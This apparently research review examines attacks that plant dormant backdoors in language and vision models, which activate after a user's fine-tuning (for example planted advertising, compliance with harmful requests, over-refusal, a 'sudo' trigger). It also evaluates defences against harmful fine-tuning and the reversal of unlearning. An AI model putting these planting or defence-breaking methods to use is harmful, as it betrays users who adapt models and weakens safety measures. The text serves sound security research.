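In the main experiments, Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. They then fine-tuned each planted model, and a normal one for comparison, for 2,000 steps on harmless data. Each cell gives the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour, first for the planted model and then for the normal one:

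| Behaviour and model | Before | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 11.3 / 0.0 | 27.5 / 0.0 | 48.3 / 0.0 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 0.0 | 65.3 / 0.0 | 43.8 / 0.0 |
| Compliance, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2 / 13.9 | 51.5 / 10.6 | 82.8 / 32.6 | 93.0 / 19.8 | 73.6 / 8.8 |
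| Compliance, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 / 4.4 | 55.5 / 11.0 | 89.9 / 42.7 | 94.7 / 24.2 | 92.1 / 22.5 |
| Refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 25.2 / 3.1 | not tested |
| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 0.5 | 21.7 / 6.3 | not tested |

The advertising results are the clearest evidence that a behaviour was planted, because the normal models almost never mentioned the company. Compliance with harmful requests reached the highest rates, but some of that rise occurred because fine-tuning also accidentally weakens normal models' safety behaviour. After training on code, the normal 3-billion-weight model complied with 42.7% of these requests.

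A planted behaviour is harder to activate when it conflicts with the user's data. The answers in general instruction data contain no advertising, and after training on them, models with a planted advertising behaviour advertised in at most 0.6% of their answers. Over-refusal was also difficult to activate, because most fine-tuning data trains a model to answer.

FAB can also plant an ordinary backdoor that doesn't work until someone fine-tunes the model. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of Llama-3.2-1B meant to advertise only when the prompt contained the word "sudo". At release, it advertised in at most 0.1% of answers, with or without the word. After fine-tuning on code, it advertised in 68.1% of answers to prompts with the word and 0.1% of answers to prompts without it. A user who tested the fine-tuned model only on prompts without "sudo" would have missed the backdoor.

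At release, the planted and normal models matched closely on the planted behaviour, but less closely on other tests. Besides its drop in school mathematics, the planted Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.7% on a programming test, against 56.7% for the normal model. Its MMLU score barely changed, and its score on a science quiz rose by about 7 points. The Phi-2 model with planted advertising lost about 10 points on the same quiz. So these models don't show that a behaviour can be planted without changing any outputs, as a rescaling can be done.

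Such differences in score are a useful warning only if the user has the right model for comparison. People expect a stranger's fine-tuned model to score differently from its base, and an attacker can offer a real improvement to attract users. One planted model scored 48% on a test of Galician, compared with 42% for the normal version. Most models handle Galician poorly. After being fine-tuned on medical questions, the planted model mentioned McDonald's in 92.3% of its answers.

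### Where activation was weak

Activation depends heavily on how the user trains. Gloaguen and colleagues varied the user's settings for the advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B, with five runs of each. These are the average percentages of answers with advertising:

| User's training | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
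| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| A fifth of the learning rate | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| SGD instead of AdamW | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The FAB attack works best when users fine-tune with settings close to the main ones Gloaguen and colleagues tested. They tried nine changes to those settings on three datasets, and the advertising rate exceeded 10% in only 6 of the 27 combinations. These results support a narrower claim than their description of FAB as strongly robust to the choice of settings. Many users may still keep settings near the main ones, which are close to the defaults of a widely used training library. The attack may fail at a low learning rate because the weights move too little, but that can't explain why it also failed when the rate was doubled.

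Two other kinds of training activated the behaviour to some extent, although the attacker had simulated neither. The advertising rate was 12.0% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 6.7% to 17.0% after training the model to copy another model's output probabilities.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran all these tests on advertising in the smallest model. They didn't repeat them for compliance with harmful requests, which might survive more changes because ordinary fine-tuning already pushes models towards it.

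### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues returned to image models in November 2026. They attacked *vision encoders*, networks that turn an image into features for other tasks, and assumed that the user would retrain every layer. Their attack, Poison-then-Hide, takes effect only after the user's fine-tuning activates the backdoor and someone then shows the model an image with a faint trigger pattern.

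The attacker first searches for a pattern that would work on several simulated fine-tuned models. The attacker then trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to ignore the pattern, so the backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. Jin and colleagues think the joint training is important because clean fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor that shares few features with the user's task. When they stopped the joint training at different points, the backdoor tended to activate more strongly after fine-tuning in encoders that had learned the task better (correlation 0.54). But their mathematical analysis does not explain why fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

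In one test, the task was to sort remote-sensing photographs into 45 classes, and the attacker wanted images with the pattern to be labelled "parking lot". With the encoder ResNet-50, this happened for 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87.1% afterwards. Three other attacks reached lower rates after fine-tuning, with 22.4% for an image version of FAB, 12.3% for hibernated backdoors and 2.3% for latent backdoors. The low figure before fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the encoder couldn't yet do the task with or without the pattern. It classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

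The attacker has to anticipate the user's task, but not the exact data. When the user fine-tuned ResNet-50 on a different collection of remote-sensing photographs, the pattern changed the model's answer to "parking lot" for 87.5% of images from other classes. The figure was 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for DINOv2, two newer encoders. The attack failed when the data differed more. A backdoor built for photographs of house numbers switched the model's answer on 45.2% of the relevant images after fine-tuning on house numbers, but on only 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits. In a single run with LoRA, the attack had a success rate of 55%.

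### Detection and removal

The most direct check for FAB is a short trial fine-tune on harmless data. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, the planted behaviour appears within a few hundred steps, so a user could find it before paying for a full run. Their results across training settings suggest that the trial should use the same training method as the real run, because a trial with LoRA could miss a behaviour that full fine-tuning would activate. The user should also fine-tune a trusted model in the same way, because a rise in compliance could otherwise be ordinary erosion of safety behaviour.

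Adding random noise to the weights takes less compute than fine-tuning because it needs no training. Gloaguen and colleagues found that strong noise raised the advertising rate of the advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.3% to 99.1%. Weaker noise raised it to only 11.6% or 0.6%, so a tester should try several strengths. With strong noise, a version that the attacker had trained without the noise term also reached a rate of 94.5%, so the sensitivity isn't just a by-product of that term. Storing the weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory called *quantisation*, raised the rate to 91.8%. With 8 bits, it stayed at 0.4%.

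These results are strong, but they cover only one behaviour in one small model. Adding noise to a normal model's weights should not make it advertise McDonald's, but might weaken its refusals. A test for planted compliance would therefore need a trusted model for comparison, as would the more general fragility scores that researchers build from random perturbations.

A related attack shows how a model could pass such a test. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that appear after quantisation, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or merging (combining the weights with another model's). *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) had already shown that pruning alone could trigger a planted behaviour. When Zhan and colleagues designed a version of Llama-3.1-8B to respond only to pruning, it inserted advertising into 50% of answers after one method of pruning and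 none after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation changes the weights in roughly the same way as random noise. So a planted behaviour can appear after one kind of change to the weights but not another, and an attacker might be able to plant one that appears after fine-tuning but not after added noise. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade the noise check.

Poison-then-Hide is harder to detect, since a tester who doesn't know the pattern learns nothing from a trial fine-tune. Jin and colleagues tested two detectors designed to reconstruct the pattern. Neither flagged any of the five released ResNet-50 encoders. After fine-tuning, one detector flagged a single encoder, but its five most suspicious classes did not include the right one. Shin and Park similarly found that one of these detectors rated their concealed model as less suspicious than a clean one.

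Removing the backdoor often worked only temporarily, much as it does in unlearning. Jin and colleagues took a fine-tuned encoder and deleted the neurons that were least active on clean images, which cut the backdoor's success rate to 20% but also reduced accuracy on the photographs from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the backdoor's success rate back to 48%. Retraining the encoder with a clean one as its guide reduced the rate to below 4%, but benign fine-tuning partly restored the backdoor, to 47% in the worst case.

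One defence, CLIP-Inspector, did work on the CLIP models it was designed for. It flagged all five attacked models, and its repair cut the attack's success rate to 2.2% while keeping accuracy at 95%. It doesn't apply to other encoders.

### Larger models

Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model with more than three billion weights. They say this is because the attack requires a lot of computation, since every training step includes a whole simulated fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the heavy computation and the small models as FAB's main limitations. Still, attacks on the 1-billion-weight model took an average of only three and a half hours on one graphics processor, so the computation required is unlikely on its own to stop a well-funded attacker from trying larger models.

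Zhan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from larger models. They attacked four language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and the planted behaviour appeared in at least 20% of replies in 137 of 156 tests of quantisation, pruning and merging. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6% of harmful requests at release and 76% after one common form of 4-bit quantisation. In a preliminary experiment, benign fine-tuning could also trigger planted advertising in the same base model, although they hadn't designed the attack for that. This suggests that fine-tuning can activate planted behaviour in a model with 8 billion weights, but it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could make that happen.

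Nobody has demonstrated a comparable attack on the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of weights. Full fine-tuning of such a model is expensive, so users are more likely to choose LoRA. After LoRA fine-tuning, FAB's advertising appeared in fewer than 9% of answers. An attacker could simulate LoRA instead of full fine-tuning when building the model, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not try this.

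## Can a model be made to resist harmful fine-tuning, and does the resistance last?

The FAB attack trains a model to misbehave after someone else fine-tunes it. Developers can use the same idea for defence, training a model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. These defences change how the model responds to training while trying to preserve its ordinary outputs.

An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorted them by which of these conditions they are meant to prevent. *Anchoring* defences are meant to stop the model from learning to comply, so that its average loss on harmful requests with compliant answers, $\mathcal{L}_h$, stays high. *Self-destruction* defences let the model learn to comply, but are meant to make the same training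 ruin its general abilities, so that its average loss on ordinary tasks, $\mathcal{L}_c$, rises as $\mathcal{L}_h$ falls.

### Training against an imagined attacker

All fifteen defences build on ordinary safety training, whose loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. Zloczower and colleagues found four templates for what developers add to it:

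| Template | What the developer trains for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Refusals survive small disturbances | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text resemble noise | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model refuses, or collapses, after a simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Learning harmful answers damages ordinary abilities | SEAM, SDD |

Vaccine follows the robust-basin template, which minimises

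$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances that the developer wants the model to withstand. In some methods $\delta$ changes the weights, but in Vaccine it changes the activations at every layer. Training searches for the disturbance of limited size that most raises the loss on refusal examples, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that disturbance in place. Harmful fine-tuning makes activations drift, so the model should keep refusing as long as the drift stays within the limit, but an attacker has no reason to keep it there.

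RepNoise tries to remove the material that an attack would build on. Its template minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \mu R(\theta).$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on harmful answers, making them less likely. $R$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. RepNoise computes it layer by layer with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples. If the activations were noise, the attacker's gradient would have no useful features to strengthen. But training can make the activations resemble noise only on the developer's own harmful examples and only at the released weights.

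A look-ahead defence simulates an attack, which takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and adds a penalty that depends on how the model behaves at $\theta'$. Booster simulates a single step. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|}\right)\right].$$

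The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of length $\rho$ lowers the harmful loss. For small $\rho$ it is roughly $\rho\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|$, so Booster in effect shrinks the harmful gradient at the released weights.

A small gradient at the start may delay an attacker only briefly. Suppose an attacker trains the earlier two-weight model, with output $ab$, to output 1 at a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from $(0.1, 0.1)$, the loss falls below 0.005 after 34 steps. Starting from $(0.01, 0.01)$, where the gradient is about a tenth as large, it takes 59 steps. The weights grow by about 10% at each early step, and the gradient grows with them, so cutting the initial gradient tenfold adds only 25 steps.

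TAR simulates full fine-tuning runs of many steps and penalises unsafe behaviour at points along each run. CTRAP, like Booster, simulates one harmful step. It trains the model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token after that step, so that harmful fine-tuning should make the model increasingly useless.

SEAM couples harmful learning to damage without simulating an attack. It adds to the loss the cosine of the angle between the harmful and ordinary gradients,

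$$\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_c}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_c\|},$$

and training pushes this towards $-1$. Hibernated backdoors align two gradients so that a step on one task also advances the other. Here the gradients oppose each other instead, so a small step that lowers the harmful loss raises the loss on ordinary tasks. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss, so it does some anchoring too. SDD pursues the same coupling through its training data, by pairing harmful requests with fluent answers about something else. An attacker who trains the model to answer those requests properly should then also disrupt its ability to follow instructions.

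Zloczower and colleagues argue that all these methods protect the model only against a limited attacker, whose disturbances are small or whose simulated attack is short, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. SEAM's gradients, for instance, oppose each other at the released weights but may stop doing so once an attacker changes those weights.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

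To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. Four of the defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. The fifth, VAA, emphasises the safety examples a model learns worst, and the sixth was an unlearning method they adapted to train refusals that survive small weight changes. They attacked every defended model with LoRA at three learning rates, making 72 runs, and tested each run at 21 checkpoints up to step 3,375.

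Between release and the end of the attack, the StrongREJECT harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In one run at the highest learning rate, a Llama-2 model with Vaccine went from a harmfulness score of 0.013 to 0.393, while its average accuracy on four tests of general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

VAA on the model Zephyr was the clearest exception. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate, but the defence had already lowered general ability considerably, to 0.425 at release against 0.664 for the undefended model. On Qwen3, VAA came closer to self-destruction, although it is designed for anchoring. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. CTRAP is supposed to destroy the model, but on Zephyr ability fell only slightly, from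 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but that count includes a rise of only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final result. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass over the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed, so the defences often delayed the rise only slightly.

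The evidence is consistent with continued training moving a model out of its protected region, but Zloczower and colleagues did not measure when this happened. They ran each attack with one seed and one set of harmful examples. The attacker also trained only on harmful data, so the runs don't show whether adding ordinary examples would have preserved the abilities that some models lost. None of the six defences they tested removes information, and they did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM.

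Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise and TAR, along with several unlearning methods, in their paper on convergence rates. These are the average numbers of steps that the models, all based on Llama-3.1-8B, needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio at four learning rates:

| Defence | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
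| RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

Five of the six defences look strong at the lowest learning rate, but none lasts 70 steps at a rate ten times higher. TAR does best, but the undefended model had a head start, since it began at 48% and the TAR model at 29%.

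The two NPO rows isolate the effect of making unlearning withstand small changes to the model's weights. NPO is the unlearning method, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) adds the robustness. Adding SAM delayed recovery by 3 to 17 steps, and the largest of these differences is within the variation between runs.

### SpecDef makes training diverge

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), is an extreme form of function-preserving rescaling. It requires no training, and changing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds.

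SpecDef starts from the *singular value decomposition* of a weight matrix,

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the *singular values*, which say how strongly $W$ stretches its input in each direction. Let $T$ be a diagonal matrix with a large multiplier $\alpha$ in the positions of the largest singular values and 1 everywhere else. SpecDef replaces $W$ with $W'$ and inserts a new layer $C$ directly after it:

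$$W' = U\,T\Sigma\,V^\top, \qquad C = U\,T^{-1}U^\top, \qquad CW' = U\Sigma V^\top = W.$$

The new layer shrinks exactly what $W'$ enlarged, so the outputs stay the same. In their main experiments, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Scores on four ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

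The curvature, however, changes enormously. In the two-weight model, the equivalent is to replace $(1, 1)$ with $(10{,}000,\ 0.0001)$. The output is still 1, but the curvature rises from 2 to about $10^8$, and gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above roughly $2\times10^{-8}$. For deep networks, Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the curvature. Where a weight matrix $B$ stands between two other matrices in part of the Hessian $H$, the largest singular values of $H$ and $B$ satisfy

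$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \ge c\,\sigma_{\max}(B).$$

The factor $c$ combines singular values of the two neighbouring matrices with a measure of how well their stretching directions align with those of $B$. Increasing $B$'s largest singular value must therefore raise the curvature unless the directions are badly aligned, which is why SpecDef changes several layers and many singular values at once.

Many language models also learn nothing at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are too small to have an effect. SpecDef raises the curvature until training diverges at every higher rate, so the attacker has no usable rate.

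With a multiplier of 10,000, the defence worked against relearning. Every run on a Llama model that had undergone unlearning diverged, at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Three optimisers that account for curvature did not overcome the defence at high multipliers.

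Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score above 0.6. A multiplier of 1,000 cut this to 33 steps. Even with a multiplier of 10,000, the average score reached 0.617 after 13 steps, although at least one run diverged. Only a multiplier of one million made every run diverge at every learning rate. The acceleration was larger for GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, where a multiplier of 1,000 cut the attack from 580 steps to 16. As in the two-weight model, the change of scale speeds up training as long as training remains stable, so a developer who chooses too small a multiplier can make a model easier to attack.

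The defence also blocks all other fine-tuning, so a hospital supplier, for example, couldn't adapt the model to medical questions. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might raise the curvature only for particular kinds of data, but they haven't built one.

### The cost of undoing it

The same paper proves that an informed attacker can reverse the change. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. An attacker who is willing to train a model about $k$ times as large can reduce that value to

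$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the outputs. Training then becomes possible again once $M^{1/k}$ is small enough. If training tolerates values up to $s$, the attacker needs $k \ge \ln M/\ln s$. Squaring $M$ costs the developer nothing and only doubles the size of the model the attacker has to train.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning, and measured the extra computing resources an attacker needed. At a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large, and at ten million, about ten times as large. The overhead rose faster than the formula predicts because moderately large values in many layers compound. Even so, the most demanding attack could run on a single consumer graphics card. It needed 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory instead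 of 1.63, and 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that no method can provide security against a capable attacker by slowing convergence alone. A second theorem supports this by showing that, if the data and the network's other components are well behaved, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, where an attacker can reverse the change. The conclusion is firm for defences that work through high curvature. It may not cover a method like RepNoise, which tries to remove useful features and need not enlarge any singular value. However, RepNoise failed against ordinary fine-tuning anyway. Reversing SpecDef restores only the original speed of training, so the attacker must still teach the model any dangerous knowledge it never had.

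### Newer defences and the attacks they faced

TAR needs a fresh simulated attack for every update to the defended model, which limits how long the simulations can be. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, PATCHER. In each of 15 rounds, the developer attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, $\delta$. The developer then trains the original for 1,000 steps on the loss

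$$\tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + \tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals. The model thus learns to refuse both with and without the attacker's change. Because the developer reuses each $\delta$, training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, slightly less than TAR.

The paper also analyses how far PATCHER's gradient can be from the one that would best defend against a real attack. If the real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, the simulated one lasts $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, and both use the same data and a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error is at most about

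$$\eta\left[M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\right].$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, which is the argument for scaling up. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, which the developer can't control.

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 21% with PATCHER and 51% with ordinary refusal training. Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than ordinary refusal training.

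Those figures depend heavily on the judge. When four other language models judged the same comparison, the average rates were 10% to 17% for PATCHER and 14% to 22% for ordinary refusal training, and PATCHER's lead was only 3 to 6 points. The gap also narrowed under different attacks. After training on a different harmful dataset, PATCHER's rate was 48%, against 57% without it. At five times the learning rate, it was 64%, against 80% without it. When the attacker first trained the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals, PATCHER did slightly better than ordinary refusal training in one version of the attack and slightly worse in another. An attack in which only a fifth of the data is harmful resembles misuse of a fine-tuning service more than an attack on open weights, where nothing stops the attacker from using only harmful data.

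*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is explicitly for fine-tuning services, with one stage before release and another during the customer's fine-tuning. Before release, the developer makes the loss on harmful data flat, so that small training steps reduce it very little. Antibody uses the same penalty as Booster but adjusts the penalty's strength at every step. The developer also trains the model to keep refusing after one simulated step of harmful training.

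During fine-tuning, the provider compares how likely the model thinks the customer's answer $y$ is with how likely it thinks a generic refusal $y_r$ is:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}.$$

A safe model should be more likely to refuse when the request is harmful, so harmful examples get low scores. The provider converts the scores in each batch into weights that add up to one, so harmful examples contribute little to the update.

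Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. Unsafe replies fell from 23.9% with ordinary training to 1.2% with the full method. The flatness penalty alone reduced them only to 13.0%, compared with 9.1% for Booster. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the method's weighting, so the result for the full method is weak evidence about open-weight models. No test used more than 25% harmful data. When general instructions replaced the mathematics problems, 24.2% of replies were unsafe even with the full method.

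Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, place a gate after the model's last transformer layer to stop harmful examples from changing the layers before it. The developer runs harmful examples through the model and finds directions in which their activations $h$ have almost no component. A fixed matrix $W$ projects onto those directions, so $hW$ is close to zero for harmful examples and usually larger for others. The gate's first part computes

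$$O(h) = (hWh^\top)\,h.$$

Every term of its gradient contains $hW$ or $hW^\top$, so the gradient vanishes when both are zero. Its second part reverses the rescaling, so the outputs are preserved. In practice, the developer sets a threshold $\tau$, and the gate cuts off the gradient whenever $\|hW\|/\|h\| \le \tau$.

After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rates of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B did not change at all on any of the three datasets. The test almost guaranteed this result. The attacker had about 100 harmful examples and trained only the last five transformer layers, all of which come before the gate. On two of the datasets, the developer had used the same examples to build the gate. On the third, the developer set the threshold so that it also covered the attacker's data. The gate therefore blocked every harmful gradient, and the trained layers had nothing to learn from.

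The gate was less selective on the third dataset. It also blocked 21% of harmless training examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples from a different source can get past the threshold, and that large enough updates from them can breach the gate. More fundamentally, they assume that the attacker cannot remove, bypass or replace the gate, perhaps because the developer has encrypted it or fused it with other parts of the model. For a model whose weights are entirely public, preventing such tampering is the hardest part of the problem, and this assumption leaves it out.

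### What a delay is worth

Rosati and colleagues reply that resistance can be useful without being permanent. They distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. Slowing the loss of a model's refusals could protect a company that weakens them by accident, or one whose training process happens to reward unsafe behaviour. Making an attack take much more effort and money may also deter attackers with little of either skill or money, though not a state that wants help with weapons.

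Booster's strong result against a deliberately weak attack in TamperBench supports this argument, but most of these experiments used data that was at least partly harmful, so they provide little evidence about accidental damage to safety behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on mathematics problems alone. Afterwards, 2.1% of replies were unsafe with ordinary training, 1.4% with Booster and 1.0% with Antibody. Ordinary training did so little damage that a defence had little room to improve on it. A better test would use the kinds of harmless data that severely weaken refusals.

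The argument that defences deter unskilled attackers depends on how long they delay an attack. The 66 steps needed to undo TAR, compared with ten for an undefended model, would take an attacker minutes. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Unskilled users may not need to attack the model at all, because one skilled person can retrain it and upload the result for everyone.

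A defence that delays harmful fine-tuning is most useful in a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the learning rate and the number of steps, because it has to last only as long as the provider allows training to continue. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Antibody kept unsafe replies below 10% even when fine-tuning was extended to 100 passes over the data.

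## Can traces left inside a model predict how fast removed knowledge returns?

Relearning experiments suggest that unlearning often leaves knowledge in a model and only stops the model from using it, so it may only delay an attacker. Several research groups have therefore looked for traces of this knowledge inside unlearned models, hoping to predict how quickly it will return.

### Suppression or deletion

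A model that has lost a fact and a model that has stopped stating it can give the same wrong answers, so output tests can't tell them apart. Training on the fact and timing its return doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because the training itself teaches the fact. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, a secret edited out of a model came back after one to three steps of training on it. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. But a model that had never seen the secret might have learned it almost as fast, and the paper gives no step count for such a model. When the training text covered only the surrounding subject, the secret did not return within 50 steps.

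Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others. They first define deletion. Take the year in which the World Health Organization began, and suppose the only candidates are 1948 and 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Deletion is complete if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

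$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0.$$

In other words, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different if the true answer had been the other year. Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate whether this is true. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the rest. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of retraining, the knowledge must have come from the weights.

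The researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. In each case they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent this recovery. In one series, it reduced accuracy on the knowledge meant to be retained to 25%, yet retraining still brought back the dates.

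Two controls support the method. In the first, Deeb and Roger made up people and birth dates, then retrained a model that had never learned them on some of the dates. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge, by training the first half of its layers to learn the dates and the second half to unlearn them. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

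However, a failed attack would not prove that the knowledge had been deleted. If a model still stored each fact in a different part of its weights, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Even complete deletion would not guarantee slow recovery. For example, the one-weight model in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* starts with no information about the answer and learns it in one step.

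Facts learned in fine-tuning may also respond differently to unlearning than facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to add the invented birth dates, and two of the three unlearning methods cut the recovery ratio for those dates to below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. Most research on internal traces uses facts added this way, so its results may not apply to hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

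### Damage that relearning can undo

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* classifies unlearned models by whether relearning restores the removed knowledge and whether unlearning also damaged the knowledge meant to be kept. In one experiment, Yi-6B initially scored 78.9% on the material to be forgotten and 65.5% on the material to be retained. The experimenters then applied 100 consecutive unlearning requests using gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, and afterwards fine-tuned the model on all the forgotten data.

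| Learning rate for unlearning | Forgotten material, after unlearning | Retained material, after unlearning | Forgotten material, after relearning | Internal shift before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

The last column is the *mean PCA distance*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. For each layer, the experimenters measured how far unlearning had moved the activations in the plane of the original model's two leading directions, then averaged the distance over the layers.

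All three models looked badly damaged before relearning, but the distance was more than ten times as large in the one that did not recover. With another unlearning method, which trains on random labels, outputs predicted recovery even less well. Two models that scored 0.1% and 0.0% on the forgotten material before relearning scored 80.8% and 4.3% afterward.

The table compares only three learning rates, and the large distance was a sign of a ruined model rather than a successful deletion. The developer could also have suspected the ruin from the learning rate, which an outsider might not know.

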